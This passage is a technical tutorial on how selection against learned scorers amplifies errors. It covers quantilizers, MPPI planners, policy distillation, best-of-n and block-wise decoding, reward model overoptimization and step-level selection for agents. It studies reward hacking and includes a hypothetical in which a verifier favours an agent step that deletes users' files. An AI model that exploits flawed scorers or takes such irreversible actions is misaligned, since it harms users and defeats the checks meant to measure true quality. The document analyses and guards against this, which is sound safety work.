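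Heavy tails limit quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of the true returns and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true return of plans scoring above a threshold falls back to the base distribution's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a tiny q would then gain nothing in average true return over the base distribution, although its harm would still be at most 1/q times the base distribution's.

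The evidence on how common heavy-tailed errors are comes from scorers for language models. Kwa and colleagues examined two scorers and found that the scores were mostly close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case on random text. The light tails of the scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

Physical simulators may be more dangerous in this respect. Carey lists cases in which simulated swimmers and walkers gained energy from faulty collisions and numerical errors. If the score is the robot's speed, an unstable simulation can return a speed of a million meters per second. In a batch of 1,000 candidates, a KL limit of 1 nat would still let this plan have 22 percent of the weight. A random draw from 100 elites would pick it 1 percent of the time.

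Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A planner can clip every candidate's score at the best value the real machine could reach, such as its top speed times the length of the horizon, and reject rollouts that break physical limits. Capping the weight of any single candidate then limits the influence of overrated plans that still look physically possible.

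## Training a policy to copy the planner

Limits on weights or KL divergence apply only while the planner runs. Many groups instead use distillation, which moves the search into training by teaching a policy to output what the planner would have chosen.

The main reason to train a policy to copy the planner is speed. TD-MPC2, a widely used system that runs MPPI in a learned world model, simulates 512 candidate action sequences, each three steps long, in each of six rounds. That makes 9,216 model evaluations per action, by the count in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026). A policy needs only one pass through a network. On a simulated four-legged robot, Le and colleagues measured 15.1 milliseconds per step for MPPI and 3.8 milliseconds for a policy.

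### The procedure

1. Run the planner from many starting states and store each state with the planner's choice.
2. Train the policy to reproduce the choice from the state.
3. Let the policy, or a planner that samples around it, control the machine, and record the states it reaches.
4. Run the planner from those states, add the results to the data and train again.
5. Optionally, draw the planner's next candidates around the new policy, so that each search starts where the last one ended.

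Step 3 matters because the policy never copies the planner perfectly. If the policy brakes slightly late, the machine ends up in a state that the planner never visited in step 1, so the policy has no example to follow. Step 5 turns a single copy into a loop that can keep improving, and selection also accumulates in this step.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses all five steps in its system, BMPC. BMPC stores the mean and standard deviation of the planner's final sampling distribution and trains the policy to minimize the KL divergence from it. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 N, a policy whose mean push is off by 0.2 N has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. If both have a standard deviation of 1 N, the same error gives a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The policy therefore learns to be more precise where the planner's distribution is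 narrower. With many inputs, this worked better than copying single actions.

The stored choices become outdated as the policy and the model improve. Earlier methods replanned for at least 99 percent of the training samples at every network update. BMPC replans for 20 samples at every tenth update, or 0.8 percent of the samples, and saves the results for reuse. This adds 10 to 20 percent to the training time. Performance fell when BMPC replanned less often and improved little when it replanned more often.

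### What repetition does to selection

Suppose the policy reproduces the distribution of the winning plans exactly and the scorer's ranking never changes. As before, the best of n draws from the base distribution falls below that distribution's f quantile with probability f^n. A single draw from a policy that copies the winners has the same probability, so the best of n draws from that policy falls below the same quantile with probability (f^n)^n, or f^(n²). After k rounds of selecting and copying, the probability for a single draw from the policy is f^(n^k), the same as if the planner had picked the best of n^k draws from the base distribution once. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to train language models.

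Ten rounds with n = 64 are therefore equivalent to a single best of 64^10, or 2^60, candidates, which is 60 nominal bits. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 40.6 nats. If scores are normally distributed, one search gains 2.3 standard deviations on average, while a single draw from the final policy averages 8.8 standard deviations above the original mean. Each state takes 640 rollouts instead of about 10^18. The policy does no searching when the machine runs, so the logged selection pressure would be zero at every step.

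MPPI follows a similar rule if the policy copies the whole weighted distribution and not only its mean. Each round multiplies the density by exp(−S/λ), so k rounds have the same effect as one search at a temperature of λ/k. For example, ten rounds at λ = 1 are equivalent to one at λ = 0.1.

In practice, the identity fails for three reasons. The first is that the policy copies the planner imperfectly. If each copy captures only three of the six bits, as if n were 8, ten rounds yield 30 bits instead of 60.

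The form of the policy also matters. Most robot policies output a normal distribution, but the winners of best-of-n selection are not normally distributed. Suppose the score depends on one number and the policy is trained each round on the winners of best-of-64 selection. If the policy refits both its mean and its spread, the spread shrinks each round, as in CEM, and the mean levels off 4.3 initial standard deviations from its start, or at about 17 bits. If the policy keeps its spread fixed, the mean moves 2.3 standard deviations every round and reaches about 400 bits after ten rounds.

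Third, the scorer usually changes between rounds, because most systems retrain the model or the value function, which estimates the return after the planning horizon. If the new scorer ranks plans differently, later rounds can undo part of the earlier selection, but each round selects again for any error that remains after retraining.

### From expert iteration to BMPC

Wang and colleagues trace their loop to expert iteration, introduced in 2017 for tree search. A network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the network learns the improved moves. The Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. In continuous control, POLO (2018) kept the planner at run time and learned a value function from its results. POPLIN (2019) trained a policy on the planner's results and used that policy to propose the next candidates.

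TD-MPC2 also has a policy, which supplies 24 of the 512 candidates. It trains this policy to maximize the learned value function, not to copy the planner. Spieler and Behnke ran trained TD-MPC2 and BMPC systems with their usual planner, with a much smaller search, and with no search at all. The smaller search draws five candidates from the policy, improves each with one gradient step and executes the best one, which takes 15 model evaluations. The results are averages over seven or eight tasks and three trained models per task:

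| System | Search at run time | DeepMind Control (return) | Meta-World robot arm (success) | HumanoidBench (return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | MPPI | 657 | 67% | 150 |
| TD-MPC2 | five candidates, one gradient step | 433 | 62% | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 | none | 367 | 38% | 34 |
| BMPC | MPPI | 711 | 58% | 289 |
| BMPC | five candidates, one gradient step | 725 | 79% | 377 |
| BMPC | none | 706 | 83% | 187 |

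The HumanoidBench column leaves out a reaching task whose scores run into the thousands and would dominate the average. Both systems lost about half or more of their return on that task when run without search.

Without the planner, TD-MPC2 loses 44 percent of its return on DeepMind Control and 77 percent on HumanoidBench, while BMPC loses almost nothing on DeepMind Control and about a third on HumanoidBench. The smaller search works well only if the policy is already good. It also saves little time on easy tasks, because a GPU runs the candidates in parallel. On a task with a single input, BMPC took 18.8 milliseconds per action with MPPI and 18.2 with the smaller search.

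The better policy helps BMPC mostly through the value function. Wang and colleagues first added a policy trained to copy the planner to TD-MPC2, using it only to propose candidates, and performance did not improve. It improved once the value function also learned from that policy. The planner looks just three steps ahead, so its scores depend heavily on the value function's estimate of the reward the policy would collect afterward. On seven tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, BMPC needed 90,000 steps on average to reach 90 percent of its final return, and TD-MPC2 needed 360,000.

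*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a policy that differs from the planner causes trouble. The planner collects all the data, but the value function has to predict the return from following the policy. If the value function overrates an action that the policy prefers and the planner avoids, the data never correct the error. An ordinary learning algorithm would try the action, get a poor result and lower the estimate.

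Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the policy's true average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15 percent too high for a hopping robot with four inputs and 231 percent too high for a dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 inputs, they were 746 percent too high on one task and 2,159 percent too high on another. Lin and colleagues prove that planning H steps ahead multiplies the planner's dependence on these errors by at most γ^(H−1), where γ is the discount per step. With three steps and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is only 2 percent.

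The remedy adds a term to the policy's training that rewards actions the planner was likely to take, which requires fewer than ten lines of code. With this term, the value estimates came much closer to the true returns, and the average return on the humanoid tasks was more than twice TD-MPC2's. A version that only copied the planner and ignored the value function did nearly as well on the two tasks where it was tested.

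### Learned planners

Some systems, such as the one-step planner with the learned temperature from Le and colleagues, train a network to do the planner's job without copying its choices. In 100 simulated runs of the four-legged robot, the one-step planner reached the goal every time with 512 one-step samples and took 4.3 milliseconds per step. Ordinary MPPI succeeded 83 times with 16,384 samples over 20 steps. A policy trained on the long-horizon cost, with no search at run time, succeeded 95 times.

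Chen compared four planners that push a block to a target in the same world model:

| Planner | Tasks solved | Total planning time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| LePlanner, a network with 6.8 million parameters | 16 of 16 | 5.7 |
| Small learned updater, 1,505 parameters | 8 of 16 | 59 |
| Gradient search (Adam) | 7 of 16 | 218 |
| Adapted iCEM | 2 of 16 | 49 |

The larger network solved every task in a tenth of the updater's time. Chen can't rule out that LePlanner or the world model was trained on these scenes, and the planners also represent plans differently. The iCEM row comes from a run with a smaller budget and a different replanning interval from the published planner for this world model, so it does not show what CEM can achieve.

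### Copying best-of-n into a language model

With best-of-n, a language model has to generate n answers for each one it returns, which takes n times as much compute. Sessa and colleagues avoid the extra compute by training the model until a single answer is distributed like the best of n.

The density of the winning answer relative to the original model is N·F^(N−1), as for plans, apart from a correction for ties. Its logarithm is ln N + (N−1)·ln F. Best-of-N therefore exactly solves an ordinary training problem with reward ln F and a KL divergence penalty of weight 1/(N−1). This reward depends only on how answers rank, and it mainly discourages bad ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median raises the reward by 1.6 nats, while moving from the median to the very top raises it by only 0.7.

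A policy can learn to copy the best-of-n distribution in two ways. It can train on the winning answers, which teaches it to cover all of them but can spread its probability too widely. It can also generate its own answers and learn to avoid those unlikely to win, which can leave it with too little variety. In a summarization test with N = 8, an equal mix of the two methods reduced the divergence in both directions and raised the reward about as much as the second method alone.

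A large N requires many samples, so the practical version uses the identity with n = 2. The model learns to match the best of two answers from an anchor, which is a slowly updated average of the model's past versions. In the summarization test, models that copied a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 stopped improving, and those with smaller N stopped sooner. The repeated version kept improving, and its reward at a given KL divergence was about the same as that of the fixed-N models.

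As the researchers trained Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models, its divergence from the starting model grew at a steady rate. The identity predicts this, since k perfect rounds of best-of-2 give a divergence of k·ln 2 − 1 + 2^(−k) nats, or about 0.7 nats per additional round. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage not to have to choose N or a penalty in advance. But the loop then has no built-in stopping point, and they acknowledge that too large an N eventually over-optimizes the reward model. They conjecture that a rank-based reward is harder to exploit, but did not test this.

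### Finding out where the optimization is

In the terms of Demski's *Selection vs Control*, distillation keeps the control but moves the selection from run time to training. A perfect copy controls the machine as well as the planner did without comparing any candidates, because its weights store the results of the comparisons made during training.

Running the system with the policy alone shows how much true return it loses without the search, as in the TD-MPC2 and BMPC comparison. A small loss means that the policy has learned most of what the search adds, but it doesn't measure how much selection went into the policy. The test should cover every task the system has to perform, because BMPC's loss was tiny on one benchmark and large on another.

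Changing the goal or the model after training shows how much the search adds to the policy. Suppose a policy has learned to stop the cart at the 1 m mark with pushes of 1 N and −1 N, and the mark then moves to 2 m. The best first push is now 2 N, but the policy still pushes with 1 N if the mark is not one of its inputs. A planner that runs one MPPI update around the policy's plan, with unlimited candidates, pushes with 1.38 N at λ = 2 and 1.79 N at λ = 0.2. The search therefore provides 38 and 79 percent of the change in push that a full planner would make. The same test works with a correction to the cart's mass in the model.

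Le and colleagues changed the starting conditions in a simulated traffic network, where the controller limits the flow of cars between regions. Under familiar conditions, the policy without search left 133 vehicles in the network at the end, and the one-step planner left 157. When the busiest areas started with about a quarter more cars, the policy left 9,782 and the planner left 687. The total time vehicles spent in the network differed less, by 20 percent. Le and colleagues trained the two controllers separately, so the search may not explain the whole difference.

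**Comparing predicted and true return** also works when no search is left, because most of these systems still have a value function that predicts the policy's return. Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between the two when swinging up a two-link pendulum with one input. Lin and colleagues found overestimates on humanoid tasks, so such a result does not carry over to harder machines.

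### Does the policy copy the planner's mistakes?

The policy learns to copy the planner's choices, including those the model scored too highly. Fitting many similar examples largely cancels errors that vary between searches, as averaging candidates does, but it doesn't remove persistent model errors. Correcting the model later fixes the planner immediately, but the distilled policy has to be retrained.

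The evidence that policies inherit the model errors a planner exploits is indirect. The values in TD-MPC2 stayed inflated even as new data arrived from the real simulator. Chen's small updater learned to imitate another optimizer's improvements to the world model's predicted cost, with no reward for solving the task. It succeeded less often after extra updates, which suggests that it was optimizing the same flawed target as its teacher.

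The policy did better than the planner on one Meta-World task, where a robot arm has to carry a puck past a wall. All three trained BMPC models failed when they used MPPI, but two succeeded with the policy alone. The policy had apparently not learned whatever the final search did wrong. It may have averaged over many searches from earlier in training, but three models are too few to tell.

The direct test would be to distill a planner known to exploit its model and see whether the policy fails in the same way, but none of these groups ran it. Anyone who trains a policy in a loop can run a similar check by saving the policy after every round, running it without search in the real system or a reference simulator, and plotting its true return against its KL divergence from the first policy. If the true return peaks and then falls while the predicted return keeps rising, the policy from the peak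 is the one to use, and the model or the scorer needs correcting before the next round.

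## Best-of-n decoding in language models

Sessa and colleagues train a model to answer as if it had picked the best of n samples. Plain best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and repeats the selection for every answer.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the text so far. The scorer is either a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct. A verifier can be another network or a program, such as a set of software tests.

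| Part of the planner | Best-of-n on full answers | Selection block by block | Agent choosing its next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | a complete answer | the next block, for example 32 tokens | the next command or message |
| Base distribution | the model's own sampling | the same, given the text so far | the same, given all results so far |
| Scorer | rates the finished answer | estimates how good the finished answer will be | rates the proposed step |
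| Horizon | the end of the answer | the block, plus the estimate for the rest | the step, plus any estimate for the rest |
| First action | the whole answer | one block | one step |
| New information before the next search | none | none | the reply of the tool, website or user |

Best-of-n on full answers commits to the whole plan. With the loaded cart, this let the dynamics model's errors build up until the end. Text has no such errors because the new state after each token is the old text plus that token, so the method needs no dynamics model and has nothing to measure. Choosing one block and then sampling again resembles replanning, but it brings no new information and can't correct a mistake by the scorer.

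When a user replies, a program runs or a website returns a page, the next state depends on something the model did not write and may have predicted badly. Sampling again provides feedback, as it does for the cart, only after such an event.

MPPI can average two steering plans, but the average of two sentences is meaningless, so softer versions of best-of-n for language models have to draw one of the candidates at random. The bounds on density ratios for plans that are drawn rather than averaged therefore apply directly to language models. A language model's samples are also usually sensible answers, while most random steering plans are poor.

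### Selecting block by block

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) have the base model write K continuations of M tokens each. A prefix scorer rates them, the highest-rated one is added to the answer, and the next K continuations start from there. The user can read each continuation as soon as it is chosen, whereas best-of-n on full answers shows nothing until all n are complete.

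The prefix scorer estimates the average reward of the finished answer if the base model wrote the rest, so it plays the same role as a planner's terminal cost. One way to train it is to have the base model finish many answers and fit the scorer at every position to the final reward. Another approach uses the fact that the value of an unfinished text is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by their probabilities, so only completed answers need a reward. In a test with answer length as the reward, the second approach's predictions were much less noisy. Both approaches assume that the base model writes the rest of the answer without any selection, although the method keeps selecting among candidates as it writes.

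The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it, so the KL divergences of the blocks add up. Choosing among 16 candidates contributes ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats. Eight such choices take the answer 14.7 nats from the base distribution with only 128 block samples. Best-of-n on full answers would need about 6.5 million answers to get that far. The table shows a 256-token answer with 16 candidates per block, so each row generates the same 4,096 tokens:

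| Blocks | Tokens per block | KL divergence (nats) | Full answers needed for the same KL | Ideal gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.8 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 128 | 3.7 | 106 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 64 | 7.3 | 4,200 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 14.7 | 6.5 million | 5.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 29.4 | 15 trillion | 7.1 |

The figures in the last column hold if the reward is a sum of independent, normally distributed contributions from the blocks and the prefix scorer makes no errors. Under these assumptions, selecting block by block over eight blocks raises the reward almost as much as picking the best of 6.5 million full answers, which scores 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. The KL figures are upper bounds because short blocks are often identical, which leaves the scorer fewer distinct options.

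Mudgal and colleagues first tested the method with answer length as the reward, which a program can measure exactly. Choosing the best of six candidate blocks at each step gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing the best of 50 full answers. This is consistent with adding up the KL divergence from each choice, since three choices among six give a total of 2.9 nats, as does one choice among 50.

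With rewards learned from human preferences, block selection did worse than best-of-n selection over full answers at the same KL divergence, both for helpful and harmless replies and for summaries. This is likely because the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model. On test pairs of complete replies, they picked the preferred one only 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the reward model. Smaller blocks also gave a worse trade-off between quality and KL divergence, though Mudgal and colleagues did not test blocks longer than 32 tokens. Selecting for helpful and harmless replies also made the replies longer. A length penalty kept their length stable, but the selected replies then won a smaller share of comparisons.

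*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favorable result. On 1,024 prompts, choosing among four candidate blocks every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward (the lowest reward across several objectives) than choosing among 16 full answers of 256 tokens. But a 256-token answer takes 16 such choices, which add up to as much as 10.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16. The gain may therefore come from selecting in blocks or from applying more than five times as much selection. Mudgal and colleagues restrict their comparisons to less than 10 nats because, beyond that, the selected answers show clear signs of overfitting to the reward model.

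Training and run-time selection also share one budget for divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues started from a model that training on preference pairs had already moved about 2.5 nats from the base model. Block selection with K = 8 added another 2.5 nats, and the result was about as good as block selection with K = 32 on the untrained model at the same total divergence. A model that has already had such training has therefore used part of the budget before best-of-n is added.

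### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where selecting answers with a reward model stops helping. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. A smaller model then chose the best of n answers from a language model, and the gold model scored the chosen answer.

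With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from the base model's average, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α sets how fast the reward first rises, and β how strongly further selection lowers it. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at 2.25 nats, or about 25 answers, the gain falls to zero at 9 nats, or about 22,000 answers. In that case, choosing among three or four answers achieves roughly three quarters of the maximum gain.

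The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 answers (5.9 nats) and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (10 nats). The curve depended on the reward model in ways that matter for choosing n:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
- A larger language model gained less from selection, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
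- Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same damage.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can't be used to compare the strength of different optimization methods. A change in wording can increase the divergence without changing the reward. The same caution applies to choosing block by block. Choosing the best of 16 blocks eight times gives the same KL divergence as choosing the best of 6.5 million full answers once, but it doesn't necessarily improve or worsen the answer as much.

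Independent, normally distributed errors would not explain the fall, because the true reward would then keep rising with the score, as in the optimizer's curse example. Either the errors have a different distribution or the reward models overrate particular kinds of answers. Bakshi and Bose found the same shape in robots, where curves of the form a·d − b·d² explained 79 to 99 percent of the variation in true return across temperatures, depending on the task.

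*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL budget. The gold model has 70 billion parameters and the reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explains 97 to 99 percent of the variation and holds both for best-of-n and for reweighting the base model's distribution by the reward. In both studies a model replaces the human judges. Reward models may therefore make different mistakes when they learn from people, who tire, disagree and sometimes can't tell two answers apart.

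### When more answers make things worse

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain how reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model, arises in best-of-n. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers is ε, the mean squared error on the chosen answers is at most n·ε², because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. The root-mean-square error is then at most √n·ε. The possible loss from this error grows with n, while the loss from not having drawn a good answer shrinks roughly as 1/n.

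If rewards run from 0 to 1 and good answers are common, the total loss from sampling n answers is about 1/n + √n·ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, where ε is the reward model's error. With ε = 0.01, the loss is lowest at about 34 answers, where it is 0.09, or nine times ε. Huang and colleagues prove that for some problems no choice of n does much better, although another selection rule can reduce the loss to the order of ε.

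That rule weights answers by max(0, (r − c)/β), where r is the reward model's score, c is a cutoff and β is a strength setting. The same linear weights gave robots the best guarantee against errors of a known spread. The algorithm draws n answers and computes c from their scores. It then goes through the answers in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base model.

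Here β limits the selection, and n only has to be large enough to carry it out. If the highest possible reward is 10 times β, a small multiple of 10 answers is enough. Accepting answers the same way but with exponential weights can take about 22,000 answers (e^10).

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with ordinary best-of-n at n = 8,192, which is 8 nats. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), college and school questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the lift in accuracy over a single answer, in percent, for four reward models:

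| Test and rule | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | Gemma-RM (2 billion) | Llama-RM (3 billion) | Armo-RM (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-n | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| GSM8K, cautious rule | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| MMLU, best-of-n | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MMLU, cautious rule | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MATH, best-of-n | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |
| MATH, cautious rule | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |

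The cautious rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but only its advantage on GSM8K with the smallest reward model is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The comparison also favors the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each entry and left n at 8,192. The reward model mattered more than the rule. With best-of-n on GSM8K, the lift ranged from −5.6 to 13.1 depending on the reward model. Huang and colleagues suspect that the rules differ so little because each answer is either right or wrong, a case in which best-of-n already has a nearly optimal guarantee under their theory.

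*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows. Accuracy kept rising with n under the paper's own method, which scores answers pessimistically when they are unfamiliar to the reward model.

### Softer selection with a temperature

Soft best-of-n samples one of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score. MPPI uses the same exponential weighting. The temperature λ limits how strongly the selection favors high scores, however large n becomes.

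Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this temperature to avoid reward hacking. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, takes answers with known scores and true rewards and finds the setting at which the true reward peaks. For soft best-of-n it fixes n and tunes the temperature. If n is so small that even the top-scoring answer falls short of the peak, no temperature reaches it. (Khalaf and colleagues write the weights as exp(λr), so a high λ in their paper means hard selection.)

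Best-of-Poisson is a version of best-of-n with a single setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and returns the best of that many answers. At μ = 0.5 it generates 1.5 answers on average, and the winner's average quantile is 0.57, compared with 0.50 for a single answer and 0.67 for the best of two, so it can select more gently than n = 2. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average score.

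The average true reward under best-of-n can have more than one turning point as n grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Their claim does hold if the true reward rises and then falls as the score increases. But suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its score falls between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of the best of n is then 0.8^n − 0.6^n + 1 − 0.99^n, which rises to 0.33 at n = 3, falls to 0.17 at n = 15 and climbs to 0.63 at n = 100. A sweep of n should therefore continue well past the first peak.

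### Choosing among next steps

A language-model agent writes a step, such as a shell command or a web request, receives the result, and writes the next step. With step-level selection, the model proposes several candidates for the next step and a verifier selects one to run. The next search starts from the observed result, as it does when a sampling-based planner executes the first action of its plan and then replans.

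The verifier has to evaluate a step before the step runs, unless the system can run each candidate in a copy of the environment. A coding system can apply each proposed change to its own copy, run the tests, and discard the copies. A system can't try out sending an email or paying a bill this way, so the verifier's prediction of the consequences replaces the dynamics model.

The effect of selection accumulates over steps, as it does over blocks. Choosing among four proposals at each of 30 steps adds up to 19 nats. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 deletes files that the user needs, and the agent can't recover them after seeing the result. Suppose also that the verifier rates this proposal highest whenever it appears, because it makes the workspace tidy. Without selection, the agent deletes the files in 3 percent of 30-step tasks. This rises to 11 percent with four proposals per step and 38 percent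 with 16 proposals per step.

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) tested step-level selection on robot arms. Its base model, OpenVLA, takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the arm's next small movement. RoboMonkey draws five movements from OpenVLA, fits a normal distribution to their positions and rotations, and decides by majority whether the gripper opens or closes. It then draws 16 candidates from this distribution, and a verifier with 7 billion parameters picks one. Each round takes about 650 milliseconds, so the arm gets 1.5 new commands per second. The verifier judges each movement from the current image, without any simulation.

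To train the verifier, Kwok and colleagues sampled pairs of movements from a robot policy and labeled as better the one closer to what a human demonstrator had done in the same situation. This produced 20 million comparisons without new human labels, but the verifier learns to judge how closely a movement matches a demonstration rather than whether it helps complete the task.

| Test | OpenVLA alone | With RoboMonkey |
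|---|---|---|
| Real arm, four unfamiliar tasks, ten attempts at each | 35% | 60% |
| Simulated arm, four familiar tasks | about 38% | 47.5% |
| Ten long simulated tasks, both networks retrained | 49.8% | 56.5% |

On the real arm, there were 24 successes instead of 14. The difference is probably not just luck, but its size is uncertain. For the familiar simulated tasks, Kwok and colleagues tried up to six combinations of sample counts and reported the best one for each task. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the reported success rate, just as picking the plan with the highest score inflates its predicted return.

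RoboMonkey also compares its verifier with V-GPS, an earlier scorer that learned from recorded data how promising each movement is. The movements V-GPS chose came closer to the demonstrator's as the number of candidates grew to eight, but got worse beyond that. RoboMonkey's verifier kept improving up to 64 candidates, where its error was 21 percent below that of OpenVLA's single most likely movement. A perfect verifier choosing among 10,000 candidates would have cut the error by 59 percent, so most of the possible gain depends on a better verifier.

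The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between verifiers. Bakshi and Bose found that selecting among 16 noisy movements hurt performance when the verifier was trained on 500 pairs but helped when it was trained on 2,000. In Kwok and colleagues' simulated tasks, success rose from 37.5 to 46.3 percent as the number of training comparisons increased, and the verifier beat OpenVLA alone only with more than a million comparisons. The tasks and networks differ too much for these results to show how many pairs a verifier needs.

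### Choosing n, the block length and the checks

1. Collect at least 100 prompts for which you can judge answers independently of the scorer, for example with known solutions, software tests, or people who did not label the scorer's training data. Generate a pool of a few hundred answers per prompt, then score and judge all of them. If people do the judging, use a smaller pool.

2. Calculate the average true reward for every n from this one pool. Sort the m answers to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest. If n of them are drawn at random, the answer in position k wins with probability C(k−1, n−1)/C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the top answer wins half the time, the second a third and the third a sixth. Keep n below about a quarter of the pool, because larger values depend on only a few answers per prompt.

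3. Plot the true reward and the score against n, and continue past the first peak. Choose the smallest n whose true reward is within the noise of the best, and confirm it on new prompts. If the reward falls soon after the peak, try soft best-of-n or the linear weights on the same pool before you give up on more samples.

4. Select full answers if users can wait for them. If not, start with the longest block that keeps the delay acceptable, and use the KL divergence at the peak for full answers as a first budget. If that peak was at n = 50, the budget is 2.9 nats. Eight blocks then allow 0.37 nats each. Choosing between two candidates uses up to 0.19 and among three up to 0.43, so K should start at 2 or 3, not 16.

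5. Test a prefix scorer on the blocks it will have to rank. For a few dozen unfinished answers, draw several next blocks, let the base model complete each block about 20 times, and judge the completions. Their average true reward is what the prefix scorer should predict. If the scorer can't rank blocks that start from the same text, longer blocks or full answers are the better choice.

6. Compare the length, format and tone of the selected answers with those of the base model. A steady drift in something nobody asked for is an early sign that the scorer rewards it.

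7. For agents, sweep the number of proposals over complete tasks, since the harm may come many steps after the choice. Block irreversible steps with a fixed rule or require a person's approval, so that a high score alone can never trigger them.
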